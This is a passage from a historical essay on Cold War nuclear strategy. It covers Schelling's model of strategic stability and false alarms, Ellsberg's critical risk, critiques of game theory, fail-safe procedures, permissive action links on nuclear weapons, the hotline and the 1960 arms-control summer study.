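With h at 0.5, the limit is also 0.5. At 0.49 neither country chooses to attack, and at 0.51 both do. If even one country exceeds the limit, the other has reason to attack, and the first, knowing this, attacks too. Schelling had been looking for a process that would turn a small chance of war into a larger one, but the game produced either no added danger or certain war. He got the same result when he let the countries move in turn. If both men on the stairs know that neither has quite enough reason to shoot, neither needs to worry that the other will shoot out of fear.

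### Seagulls and false alarms

Nervous men would behave differently, since a frightened man becomes gradually more likely to pull the trigger. Schelling reproduced this effect in rational governments by giving them imperfect warning systems. A radar operator can mistake an attacking bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a "retaliation" against a country that hasn't attacked. On a given budget, a government can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will therefore demand less evidence before it responds, which makes a mistaken attack more likely even though nobody has decided on war.

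Let R be the reliability of a country's warning system, meaning the chance that the system detects a real attack in time. Let B be the chance that a false alarm leads the country to attack, which rises with R, and A the chance that it attacks irrationally for some other reason. Its total chance of attacking is then P = A + B − AB. If P* and R* are the corresponding numbers for the other country, the first country can expect

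V = (1 − P)(1 − P*) + P(1 − P*)(1 − R*)h − P*(1 − P)(1 − R)h

The first term is the chance of peace, which is worth 1. The second is the gain from attacking a country whose warning fails, and the third is the loss from suffering such an attack. A higher R reduces that loss but causes more false alarms, which reduce the chance of peace. At the best setting, raising R slightly would increase the expected loss from mistaken war by as much as it reduced the expected loss from surprise attack.

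When the other country becomes more likely to attack, the third term grows, and it usually makes sense to accept more false alarms. But Schelling noted that if the other country's warning system also improves a great deal, a mistaken attack on it would have worse consequences, and the best response may be to make one's own system less sensitive.

He assumed that each country watches the other's current settings and picks its own best reply, without considering how the other will react. The other country then does the same. If they reach a pair of settings that neither wants to change, this is an equilibrium, and it is stable if the countries return to it after a small disturbance. Schelling's condition for stability was that the product of the two countries' responses to each other must be less than 1:

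(dB₁/dB₂) × (dB₂/dB₁) < 1

The first factor is how much country 1 raises its chance of a mistaken attack when country 2's chance rises slightly. The second is how much country 2 raises its chance in response to country 1's. The two factors come from different countries' rules, so their product need not be 1. If both came from the same equation, they would be reciprocals and their product would always be 1.

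Schelling stated this in two sentences, without a graph or an example. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose that each country's chance of attacking is 0.02 plus half the other's. Both chances start at 0.02 and adjust at the same time each round. The last column shows the result if each country adds 1.1 times the other's chance instead of half.

| Round | Response of 0.5 | Response of 1.1 |
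|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.371 |
| 18 | 0.040 | certain attack |

In the first case, the product of the responses is 0.25. Each increase is half the size of the one before, and both countries settle at 0.04, the only number that equals 0.02 plus half of itself. In the second case, the product is 1.21. Each increase is larger than the last, and each country's fear raises the other's until war is certain.

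Because the condition applies to the product of the two countries' responses, a steady country can restrain a jumpy one. If one responds at 1.5 and the other at 0.5, the product is 0.75, and their chances of attacking settle at 0.20 and 0.12. That equilibrium is stable but hardly safe, because stability in Schelling's sense means only that the danger stops growing after a shock, however great it was to begin with. Wilson solved the equations for a made-up case to draw the missing graph. In his example, the equilibrium is stable even though neither country's chance of a mistaken attack can fall below 0.4.

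The assumption about how the countries adjust is the weakest part of the model. Economists knew it from an old theory of two competing producers, each of which sets its output as though its rival's would stay the same. Wilson points out that Schelling's teacher William Fellner had warned that this theory undermines itself, because each producer keeps finding that its forecast was wrong and has every reason to stop believing it. Two general staffs would presumably also notice that their forecasts of each other were wrong.

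Schelling also considered governments that know each other's equipment but cannot see how it is set. The same equilibrium is still possible. Both sides would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither can safely relax alone, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the two could negotiate, the best equal bargain in the simplest version of the model would be to have no warning systems. R-290 had recommended the opposite two years earlier.

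Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot see how long a commander will wait to be sure. Schelling thought the two sides might do better to improve their warning systems. The richer side might even pay for its opponent's system, since it would be safer facing an opponent less prone to false alarms.

### Why protected forces help

The argument for protecting silos and submarines, which the false-alarm model leaves out, depends on a simpler calculation that needs no feedback between the two sides. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 units if it strikes first, because some of the enemy's weapons will survive and hit back. It expects to lose 100 if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. If it believes the enemy will attack with probability q, its expected loss is 100q if it waits and 60 if it strikes, so striking first gives the smaller expected loss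 once q is greater than 0.6.

If the enemy puts its missiles where they will survive an attack, retaliation raises the loss from striking first to 95, and the threshold rises to 0.95. The government would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense, and an ambiguous radar signal could hardly make it that certain.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the critical risk. He presented it to a meeting of economists, partly to put Wohlstetter's argument into formal terms:

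critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of being struck)

Ellsberg used the formula to show how a new weapon could make its owner less safe. His example was unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had also criticized as useful mainly for a first strike. In the figures above, the missiles might raise the Soviet Union's loss to 120 if it were struck but leave it at 60 if it struck first, so its critical risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. The American critical risk would fall too.

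The critical risk and the feedback of fear are separate problems, though Ellsberg thought the feedback mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low. Schelling's first game contains a threshold similar to the critical risk. Its limit, 1 − h, approaches 1 as the gain from surprise disappears. Schelling set this game aside because it produced no spiral, but it gives a better argument for silos and submarines than the model he replaced it with. In a footnote to the game, he observed that a country could benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared this to a distrustful business partner buying the other partner a padlock for their shared vault.

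By December 1958 Schelling had made the connection explicit in a second paper, on surprise attack and disarmament. He compared the nuclear powers to two gunfighters who could each kill the other. Whoever shot first would live, so each had to hurry. If both were sure of surviving long enough to shoot back with good aim, neither would need to shoot first. The nuclear balance, he wrote, is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back.

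Schelling concluded that a treaty allowing each side more missiles could be safer than one allowing fewer, because cheating on it would take a much greater effort. This would have surprised most supporters of disarmament. Suppose that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling thought this calculation too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race.

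He also thought the United States should perhaps not want to be the only country with missile submarines that nobody could find. A Soviet government confident in its own submarines would have less reason to shoot first.

### Whether the idea came from economics

Wilson argues that Schelling brought the idea of stability from macroeconomics, whereas most accounts treat it as something strategists were bound to discover once they had thought about vulnerable bombers. Schelling had trained as a Keynesian in the 1940s, and his early work modeled how national income and total spending adjust to each other. When spending rises, incomes rise, and people spend part of the increase, which raises incomes again. If each round is smaller than the last, the economy settles down, and the "multiplier" measures the total effect.

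Schelling used to draw the two relationships as crossing lines and judge from how they crossed whether the equilibrium was stable. The 1958 paper applies the same test to two countries' chances of attacking. It also has a multiplier, equal to 1/(1 − the product of the responses). In the table's first example, the multiplier is about 1.33, so a lasting shock that adds 0.01 to one country's chance of attacking eventually adds about 0.013. Wilson also found that Schelling had called an economic model without a finite multiplier "explosive" in 1946 and described his model of attack as stable or explosive, depending on the numbers, in 1958.

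Wilson found no evidence that Schelling had read R-290 when he wrote the paper in London. The paper does not distinguish between first and second strikes or discuss whether to target cities or military forces. One sentence, as printed in the book, recommends weapons with "improved vulnerability to surprise attack", which is either a slip or the opposite of what RAND wanted.

Wilson's best evidence that other strategists took up Schelling's idea of stability comes from the drafts of "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Wohlstetter did not use the word "stability" in the November 1957 talk that Wilson quotes, but it appears in his notes for a lecture in May 1958, a month after Schelling's paper began to circulate at RAND. That September he pencilled "The balance is unstable" into a draft, crossed out the last word, and wrote instead that the balance was not automatic and that it took ingenuity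 "to devise a stable equilibrium". Kaufmann, Brodie and the Harvard political scientist Henry Kissinger had not previously described deterrence in terms of stability, but all three were doing so by 1960. Wilson concludes that the strategists already favoured policies such as dispersal and shelters, and used the new concept to justify them.

RAND's R-290 had already tied the word "stability" to protected forces in September 1956, nineteen months before Schelling's paper. On the same page, it argued that if SAC was large but unprotected, the Soviet Union could win "if and only if he struck first", so the force would invite attack. It added that the Soviet force could also be protected, and that the United States could not be sure of destroying it even by striking first. Wohlstetter and his co-authors therefore already had the word and most of the reasoning behind it. Wilson quotes R-290 on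 other points but does not discuss this passage.

Schelling's notes also mention that the physicist C. W. Sherwin had written about a "truly stable state" in 1956, though Sherwin meant one in which only the adversary was vulnerable. They add that Schelling used "stable" in his first game for the case in which both countries hold back. That meaning is close to the one strategists later adopted, and it comes from the part of the paper that draws least on Keynes.

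Wilson argues convincingly that the equations were Keynesian, but less convincingly that RAND had no idea of stability until Schelling supplied it. On that page of R-290, "stability" has its ordinary meaning and does not refer to an equilibrium. Schelling helped make it a standard for judging both sides' weapons together, including Soviet weapons that an American might be glad to see well protected. R-290 had little reason to go that far, because it was a report to the Air Force on how to defend SAC.

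Wilson is right about the order of events. RAND issued R-290 in 1956, and SAC's fifteen-minute alert had begun by the autumn of 1957. Schelling's 1958 theory cannot have caused either the alert or the report's proposals.

Wilson ends by recalling that Keynesian models failed badly in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. That failure does not refute Schelling's model just because it shares their algebra. But the economists could at least test their models against figures for income and spending. Schelling had no record of nuclear attacks from which to estimate either side's response, so he could not say whether the real product was above or below 1. He never accepted that his two careers were connected in this way.

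### Rapoport's charge against game theory

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist, blamed game theory for much of what he disliked in nuclear strategy. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategic thinking and conscience could not be reconciled. He wrote that a chess player who came to see the pieces as living souls would lose interest in who won. Rapoport knew the mathematics well. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books could hardly imagine a gentler or more persuasive introduction to game theory than his. In 1957 he had published an article that used crossing lines to test whether an arms race was stable.

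He was not the only critic. Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, describes a backlash that included Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, and scholars who objected to treating war as a game. Wohlstetter later recalled in The New York Review of Books that he had answered a similar complaint from Blackett in an essay called "Sin and Games in America". *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, criticized Schelling more carefully, portraying him as someone who saw the limits of game theory but still hoped to give national defence a more or less scientific foundation.

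Schelling reviewed Rapoport's book in 1964. He reduced it to two claims, "strategic thinking is bad" and "game theory is to blame", and rejected both. He called the second "not a bad guess" but wrong. Forty years later he still denied that any theoretical contribution to security studies had depended on game theory at all. The Nobel committee nevertheless gave him its economics prize in 2005 for game-theory analysis, which he said surprised and somewhat perplexed him.

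The 1958 paper mostly supports Schelling. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours reading a textbook on game theory, tried a game, found that it did not produce the spiral he was looking for, and built something else. Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, recalled finding as a student that one could follow much of *The Strategy of Conflict* without formal game theory. Still, Schelling's denial went too far, because the limit of 1 − h came from a game, as did his demonstration that two governments can each choose sensibly and both end up in greater danger.

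Rapoport's moral objection does not depend on where the mathematics came from. Schelling wrote in his second paper that the immediate aim of measures against surprise attack was "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". By this reasoning, a weapon that could only kill civilians was defensive, because its owner had no use for it in a first strike. He quoted with approval Brodie's remark that deterrence might even require "super-dirty bombs". He compared the two populations to the hostages that enemies once exchanged to guarantee a promise, and thought that in a lawless world nothing else might hold distrustful governments to a bargain. A strategist could reach these conclusions without a payoff table. If they are wrong, the fault lies with deterrence by threatening cities, which Brodie had proposed before anyone applied game theory to it.

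### 1914 and Pearl Harbor

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) objects to the view of the past behind the theory. He argues that Schelling and his colleagues believed military technology could bring about a war that nobody wanted, and that they took much of this belief from their interpretations of two episodes. They thought that mobilisation timetables had forced Europe's governments into war in the crisis of July 1914 before diplomacy could stop them, and that the attack on Pearl Harbor had come out of nowhere.

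According to Gavin, most historians today think that the governments of 1914 went to war through a deliberate political process. In 1941 the Roosevelt administration demanded that Japan give up its conquests in South-East Asia and its holdings in China. Gavin compares this to a hypothetical American demand in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe, combined with an attempt to cut off the supplies it needed to survive. The American and Japanese governments both understood that war was very likely, although the place of the Japanese attack was a surprise.

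Gavin adds that the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States still had far more nuclear striking power. Their relations improved without the balance that the theory called for. He also doubts that Schelling's pursuit of stability is consistent with his advice, in the same years, to pressure the Soviet Union by raising the risk of war. Strategists have never agreed on a definition of stability.

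The 1958 paper mentions neither 1914 nor Pearl Harbor, and its equations do not depend on either episode. Gavin's objection is about how much the equations leave out. Schelling treated the chance of an attack for reasons other than a false alarm as an input to his model, and he had no theory of how a quarrel over Berlin or an oil embargo might raise it. If most of the danger of war comes from such quarrels, as Gavin believes, then adjusting the warning systems can remove only a small part of it.

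Pearl Harbor fits Ellsberg's idea of critical risk better than it fits the idea of an attack out of nowhere. RAND noted in R-290 that Japanese planners had debated whether their chances of success were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most leaned towards the lower figure, but they attacked anyway because waiting looked worse. Gavin's point applies here, since American diplomats could have made war seem less certain to Japan. So does Wohlstetter's, since commanders could have made the fleet harder to destroy.

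## Accidental war, weapon locks and the hotline, 1958 to 1963

The fifteen-minute alert that protected SAC's bombers from surprise attack also made accidents and mistaken launches more likely. The bombers stood fuelled with their bombs on board, and their commanders had little time to check whether a warning was real.

Crews kept the nuclear material for early bombs in a capsule outside the weapon until they needed it. "Sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside, began to replace these bombs in 1957. Stevens (2001) describes the period when both types were in use in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. He was an engineer at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons. When SAC first put bombers on ground alert, it loaded older bombs with the capsule already in a mechanism that could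 push it into place. The Atomic Energy Commission learned of this only when the capsules, which gave off heat, began to cause reliability problems. The control box in the aircraft also let a crew arm a bomb with two simple switch movements. Sandia designed a safer box, but the armed services at first declined to pay for it.

### The fail-safe procedure

In R-290, RAND had proposed a way to launch bombers on a doubtful warning without starting a war. The bombers would fly towards their targets as far as a fixed point well short of Soviet territory, and any crew that reached it without receiving a coded order to attack would turn back. The obvious alternative was to send the bombers off with orders to attack and recall them if the alarm proved false.

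The difference matters when radios fail. Suppose that 100 bombers leave on a false alarm and each has a 99 per cent chance of receiving a message. Under the recall system, the chance that all 100 receive the recall is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so at least one bomber will probably fly on. Under the fail-safe procedure, they all turn back because they receive no order to attack. In a real war, about one bomber in 100 would miss the order and turn back by mistake, which is a small loss.

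Bombers that need a "positive signal" to attack won't receive it if the enemy destroys the headquarters or the transmitters. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) called such signals essential to avoiding accidental war, and wanted much more money for command posts and radio links that could survive an attack. Unlike a bomber, however, a missile cannot be turned back. For the growing number of dispersed weapons, Wohlstetter and Rowen suggested locks that would open only with a coded combination from a responsible military command.

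By the spring of 1958 SAC had adopted the fail-safe procedure, which it later called "positive control". That April an American news agency reported that bombers had taken off towards the Soviet Union after radar operators picked up unexplained echoes. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, protested at a press conference on 18 April. Soviet radars picked up meteors too, he said, and if Soviet bombers responded in the same way, the two fleets might see each other and conclude that war had begun. Dulles was also worried about surprise attack across the Arctic, and the United States asked the UN Security Council to support an inspection zone there. The Soviet Union vetoed the proposal on 2 May.

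Gromyko's protest was propaganda, but he had found a real gap in the fail-safe procedure. The procedure protected against an American mistake only if the Soviet Union did not react to the approaching bombers, and a Soviet radar operator could not know that they would turn round.

### Accidents and decisions

Schelling (1960) took up this problem in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Air Force Association's magazine reprinted that December. He argued that accidents do not cause wars, because somebody has to decide to start one and an accident can only prompt that decision. Deterrence therefore applies to accidental war as well, but it is harder when a government already fears an attack, as Ellsberg's critical risk implies.

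A force can therefore be prone to accidents without being prone to accidental war. Schelling's example was airborne alert, in which some bombers are always flying with their weapons. This probably causes more crashes than ground alert. But a government with bombers safely in the air can wait for better evidence of an attack, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to panic.

Two incidents in 1961 showed he was right on both points. In January a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One landed by parachute with little damage and the other broke apart on the ground, but neither exploded. According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed it.

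On the night of 24 November, SAC headquarters lost all its links to the North American air defence command and the early-warning radars. Their routes were supposed to be independent, so General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, had to consider that an attack had cut them. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines and waited. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation recounts that the crew of a B-52 on airborne alert near Thule, Greenland, then reached the radar station by radio and reported that it was intact. Goldstein and Miller write in *Accidental War* that Power later explained he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure.

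Schelling had no figures for weighing one effect against the other. His distinction makes it easy to overlook that a bomb exploding over North Carolina would have been a catastrophe even without a war.

### Iklé's study of the people who handled the bombs

Neither the fail-safe procedure nor airborne alert could stop someone with access to a weapon from setting it off. Fred Iklé, a RAND sociologist, studied that risk with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958) treated mechanical faults, human error and deliberate acts as parts of one problem.

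One obstacle was that no such detonation had ever happened, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose that crews have handled bombs 10,000 times without a detonation. If the true risk each time were 3 in 10,000, the chance of so clean a record would still be

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

or one in twenty. The record therefore cannot confidently rule out a risk that large, and at that rate another 100,000 handlings would produce about 30 detonations. These figures are invented, but the same caution applies to the whole nuclear age. There has still never been an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation, as Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, points out, and nobody can say how much of that is luck.

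In January 1958, Stevens briefed the Air Force's own safety group on a missile warhead. The group concluded that anyone who knew the circuits and had a little equipment and time could deliberately set it off at full force. The same was true of every other warhead the group had investigated. It proposed relying on guards to prevent this.

Iklé also proposed that two people always be in charge of critical controls, that weapons carry coded locks, and that designers make more use of environmental sensors. Feaver (2017) explains that these sensors prevent a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes in altitude, that its intended use produces. A warhead that someone drops or tampers with on a bench never goes through that sequence.

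Sandia was already working on the sensors, and Iklé visited the laboratory to see them. They were unpopular. Some people called them "goof-proofers", and the Air Force told a Sandia manager that it had no goof-offs. An Army officer objected that a sensor designed to respond to re-entry might interfere with his missile's own arming equipment, so the engineers turned it round to respond to the launch.

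Iklé remembered his study as a swift success. In an article that Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reprints, he recalled that RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon and that LeMay, on hearing of it, ordered action on every recommendation. LeMay may well have pushed through the two-person rule, which cost little and suited his belief in discipline. Stevens credits the study with helping to bring about the formal screening of people in sensitive posts. In June 1960 the Defense Department also required "positive measures" against deliberate unauthorised use in every nuclear weapon system, a requirement that Stevens connects with Iklé's concern. LeMay's orders did not put coded locks on the weapons in Europe, which took another four years and a good deal of help from outside the Air Force.

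### How the lock works

The first permissive action link, or PAL, was an electromechanical switch inside the weapon that interrupted the arming circuit. To close the switch, a soldier plugged in a portable controller and entered a number, which the controller turned into a series of electrical pulses. If the pulses matched the switch's setting, the circuit closed and the weapon could arm as usual; otherwise the weapon stayed inert. The number came from a higher headquarters, so the people guarding the weapon did not need to have it.

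A lock and a sensor can both be switches in the same circuit. The sensor should close the circuit as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, because it guards against accidents. The lock, which guards against unauthorised use, should close the circuit soon after a valid order arrives so that the weapon is ready in time. Sandia had separate groups design them as separate parts.

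The switch came out of work on preventing accidents. Soldiers would place demolition charges by hand to destroy bridges or tunnels, so engineers could not protect these weapons with a sensor that detected a distinctive fall or acceleration. Donald Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that responded to an artificial signal instead. In 1960 two of his colleagues described it at a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs.

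That December Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the nuclear programme. The law required American nuclear weapons to stay in American custody. The visitors found allied aircraft on alert, loaded with American bombs, with an allied pilot in the cockpit and a single young American sentry on guard. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

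Agnew saw that Sandia's switch would give the United States better control than a sentry could. The committee could press for this. Ramey explains in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Defense Department to keep the committee fully informed of its atomic activities, although the department preferred to report only what it considered significant.

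### Kennedy's order

Kennedy doubted whether the arrangements in Europe were legal. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. Officials and officers conducted three secret studies in 1961 and early 1962, and some of them thought guards were enough without any hardware. The services also objected to Sandia's name for the device, a "prescribed" action link, and insisted on "permissive" instead.

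Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options in a memorandum attached to The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A lock might serve four purposes:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirement of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

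Wiesner thought that the available locks would probably stop one deranged person and would deter troops from acting without orders. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Some officers feared that the locks would delay them. Wiesner answered that in an emergency headquarters could give the American custodian in the field the number that opened the lock, and the weapon would be as ready as before.

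On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the most extensive of Wiesner's five options, which covered all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

RAND can claim the first known proposal for a weapon lock. Even Stevens, who had every reason to favour his own laboratory, thinks Iklé's lock sealed inside the warhead was perhaps the earliest form of the idea. RAND's work also influenced the weapons laboratories, where John Foster's research on control at Livermore in California drew partly on Iklé's. But Sandia built the switch for another purpose, Agnew saw a new use for it, and the Joint Committee and Kennedy pressed for action. Without Iklé's study, the sentry would still have stood beside the aircraft and Wilkes's switch would still have existed. RAND probably made the idea familiar to the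 engineers sooner.

The locks removed an objection to sending more nuclear weapons to Europe, and the American stockpile there grew to about 7,300 by 1971. A critic could fairly say the analysts made an arms build-up respectable. Their defenders can answer that the weapons were going to Europe anyway and were safer with locks.

### Eight zeros

Many officers resented the locks. Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help with failing batteries and code procedures, and Stevens recalls that they also had to calm some extreme resentment. According to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list, senior generals thought Kennedy was inexperienced and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

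The 1962 order did not cover SAC's Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States. In August 1963 officials put off a decision on locking them until they had a feasibility report, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had installed a code panel but set the code to 00000000, because it worried more about delay than about an unauthorised launch. The military disputed this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, as reported in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

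Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual, under which the eight code switches in the launch centre normally stood at zero and the launch checklist had no step for entering another number. He also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, the year SAC removed the enabling code from the launch centres and fitted panels that needed a code from higher authority.

Blair based his claim that the switches stayed at zero during an actual launch sequence partly on his own memory and that of other crew members. But SAC's history establishes the more important point, that the crews had whatever code they needed until 1977, so the panel could not have stopped two crews from launching without orders.

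SAC changed the panels to save money by using fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep on duty. That broke the rule that two people must watch each other, and a real code made up for it. Commanders in Europe had also had a reason to accept the locks, because they wanted more weapons and Kennedy would not send them without locks. For fifteen years the locks had offered Minuteman crews only the prospect of delay, and civilian arguments about safety had not been enough to bring about the change.

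### The hotline

Locks and fail-safe orders gave an American president more control over American weapons, but they could not solve the problem Gromyko had raised of how one government would know what the other was doing. Schelling had argued in 1960 that after an accident it might help simply to tell the other side that it was an accident and ask it to wait until the situation was clear. He admired Peter Bryant's thriller *Red Alert*, in which a rogue SAC general sends his bombers to attack and the American and Soviet governments have to negotiate a way out within hours.

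Schelling also thought that if both sides went on full alert, each might be afraid to relax first, because the other could then attack. He wanted facilities for quickly negotiating a "synchronized relaxation", and observers on call whom a government could invite to its bases to confirm that it was standing down. He admitted that observers might also help an enemy find targets.

Schelling was one of several people with similar ideas. Christian Herter, who followed Dulles as Secretary of State, had called in February 1960 for exchanges of information to prevent dangerous misunderstandings, and Schelling quoted him. Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, campaigned that year for a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders. The physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and Gerard Smith promoted it inside the State Department. Schelling's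 article in the *Bulletin* did not specify a permanent line.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both governments a reason to set up a direct line. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's long first offer of a settlement. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than diplomatic channels. The two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link in reserve. Text was easier than speech to translate accurately, and it gave each leader time to think before answering.

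The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the hotline agreement better than anything Schelling wrote, though he and the other strategists had made sure that a simple proposal was ready. Either government can lie over a hotline, so it helps only when both want to avoid war. But neither gives up much by installing one, and either can ignore the messages it receives.

The United States adopted measures, such as locking its weapons and turning back its bombers, that helped it even if the Soviet Union did nothing in return. These measures did not require it to believe any Soviet promise. The observers Schelling proposed would have had to enter military bases, as would the inspectors in the Arctic zone that the Soviet Union had vetoed in 1958. Neither government was ready to allow that in 1963.

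## The 1960 summer study and the new meaning of arms control

One conference had already failed over whether to let inspectors onto military bases. In November 1958 experts from five Western and five Communist countries met in Geneva to discuss safeguards against surprise attack. A report by the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) had prepared the Americans for "discussions (not negotiations)". Wohlstetter advised their delegation, and his "Delicate Balance of Terror", still unpublished, circulated among the Western delegates when they met in Washington beforehand. Schelling recalled the paper's immediate impact in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013).

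The two sides had come to Geneva to discuss different things. William Foster, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense who led the American delegation, had instructions to keep to the technical and military side of inspection. According to a memorandum by President Eisenhower's science advisers that accompanies the *Letter From Killian to Herter*, the Soviet delegates refused to discuss monitoring without limits on arms. The Soviet delegates proposed an inspection zone extending 800 kilometres on either side of the line that divided Europe, and they refused to discuss long-range missiles. The talks stopped in December without agreement.

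A few weeks later, Foster explained the Soviet position to Dulles, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. He said that secrecy was a valuable military asset for the Soviets because hiding a missile base protected it, as hardening did. By Wohlstetter's own reasoning, Western inspectors would have made the Soviet force easier to destroy.

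George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist on the delegation, had meanwhile begun to worry about American bases. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records his warning that inspection would show the Soviet Union how American forces were deployed and protected. If inspection failed to give warning of an attack, the Soviets would have gained a great deal from it. Nobody had found a way to monitor missile submarines. Kistiakowsky and others in the delegation now thought inspection worthwhile only with limits on weapons, such as a ceiling on missiles or on the number of bombers in the air at once. This brought them close to the Soviet agenda on this point.

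The Americans also felt that the Soviets had been better prepared. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the Soviet experts instantly saw the weak points in Western proposals because they had had a strong group working on disarmament since the war. The science advisers wanted a permanent staff in place of groups thrown together before each conference. The staff would give research contracts to organisations such as RAND and hold conferences that might last a whole academic summer vacation.

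### The summer at Endicott House

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, had been running a project on the technical problems of arms limitation since 1958. *From the Archives* (Boyd 2022) recounts that the project held a series of meetings in the summer and autumn of 1960 at Endicott House, an estate belonging to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Schelling remembered about twenty regulars and a dozen visitors. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) names participants including Henry Rowen of RAND; Schelling, his young colleague Morton Halperin and the lawyer Louis Sohn from Harvard; and Jerome Wiesner, the physicists Bernard Feld and Victor Weisskopf, and the mathematician Donald Brennan from MIT. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, also took part.

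The Academy had a second project under way with many of the same people. On 20 and 21 May 1960 it held a closed conference on draft essays for the autumn 1960 issue of its journal, *Daedalus*, titled *Arms Control*. Wohlstetter, Iklé and Rowen attended, and Kahn contributed an essay. Brennan edited the issue and turned it into a book, *Arms Control, Disarmament, and National Security*, the following year.

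Wiesner wrote in his foreword that the lack of public writing on arms control, which people blamed on secrecy, was due to there being nothing to publish. Even the classified literature held little on the subject, despite fourteen years of well-funded secret work on nuclear war.

Private money supported much of the new work. The Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, paid for the *Daedalus* issue and its conference. The Twentieth Century Fund published Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a short book that came out of the summer study. The historian David Atkinson, in Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, credits Harvard, MIT and the Ford Foundation with the resources behind it. RAND's analysts were therefore bringing ideas developed largely with Air Force money to a discussion the Air Force did not control.

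A British counterpart was *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), which Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar in London, wrote for the Institute for Strategic Studies. Bull defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally over the number, type, deployment or use of their weapons. He was more interested than the Americans in diplomacy and politics, and doubted that an arms race alone made states enemies.

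### A common interest without trust

Schelling set out much of the argument in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in 2005), his essay for the *Daedalus* issue. He starts from the fact that two enemies can both lose. Unless one has already decided to attack, both gain from reducing the advantage of striking first, even when each has that advantage. Both also want to avoid false alarms, keep third parties from dragging them into a war, and perhaps save money on weapons that cancel each other out.

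None of this requires trust. Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other could even keep the two sides from seeing clearly what they had in common.

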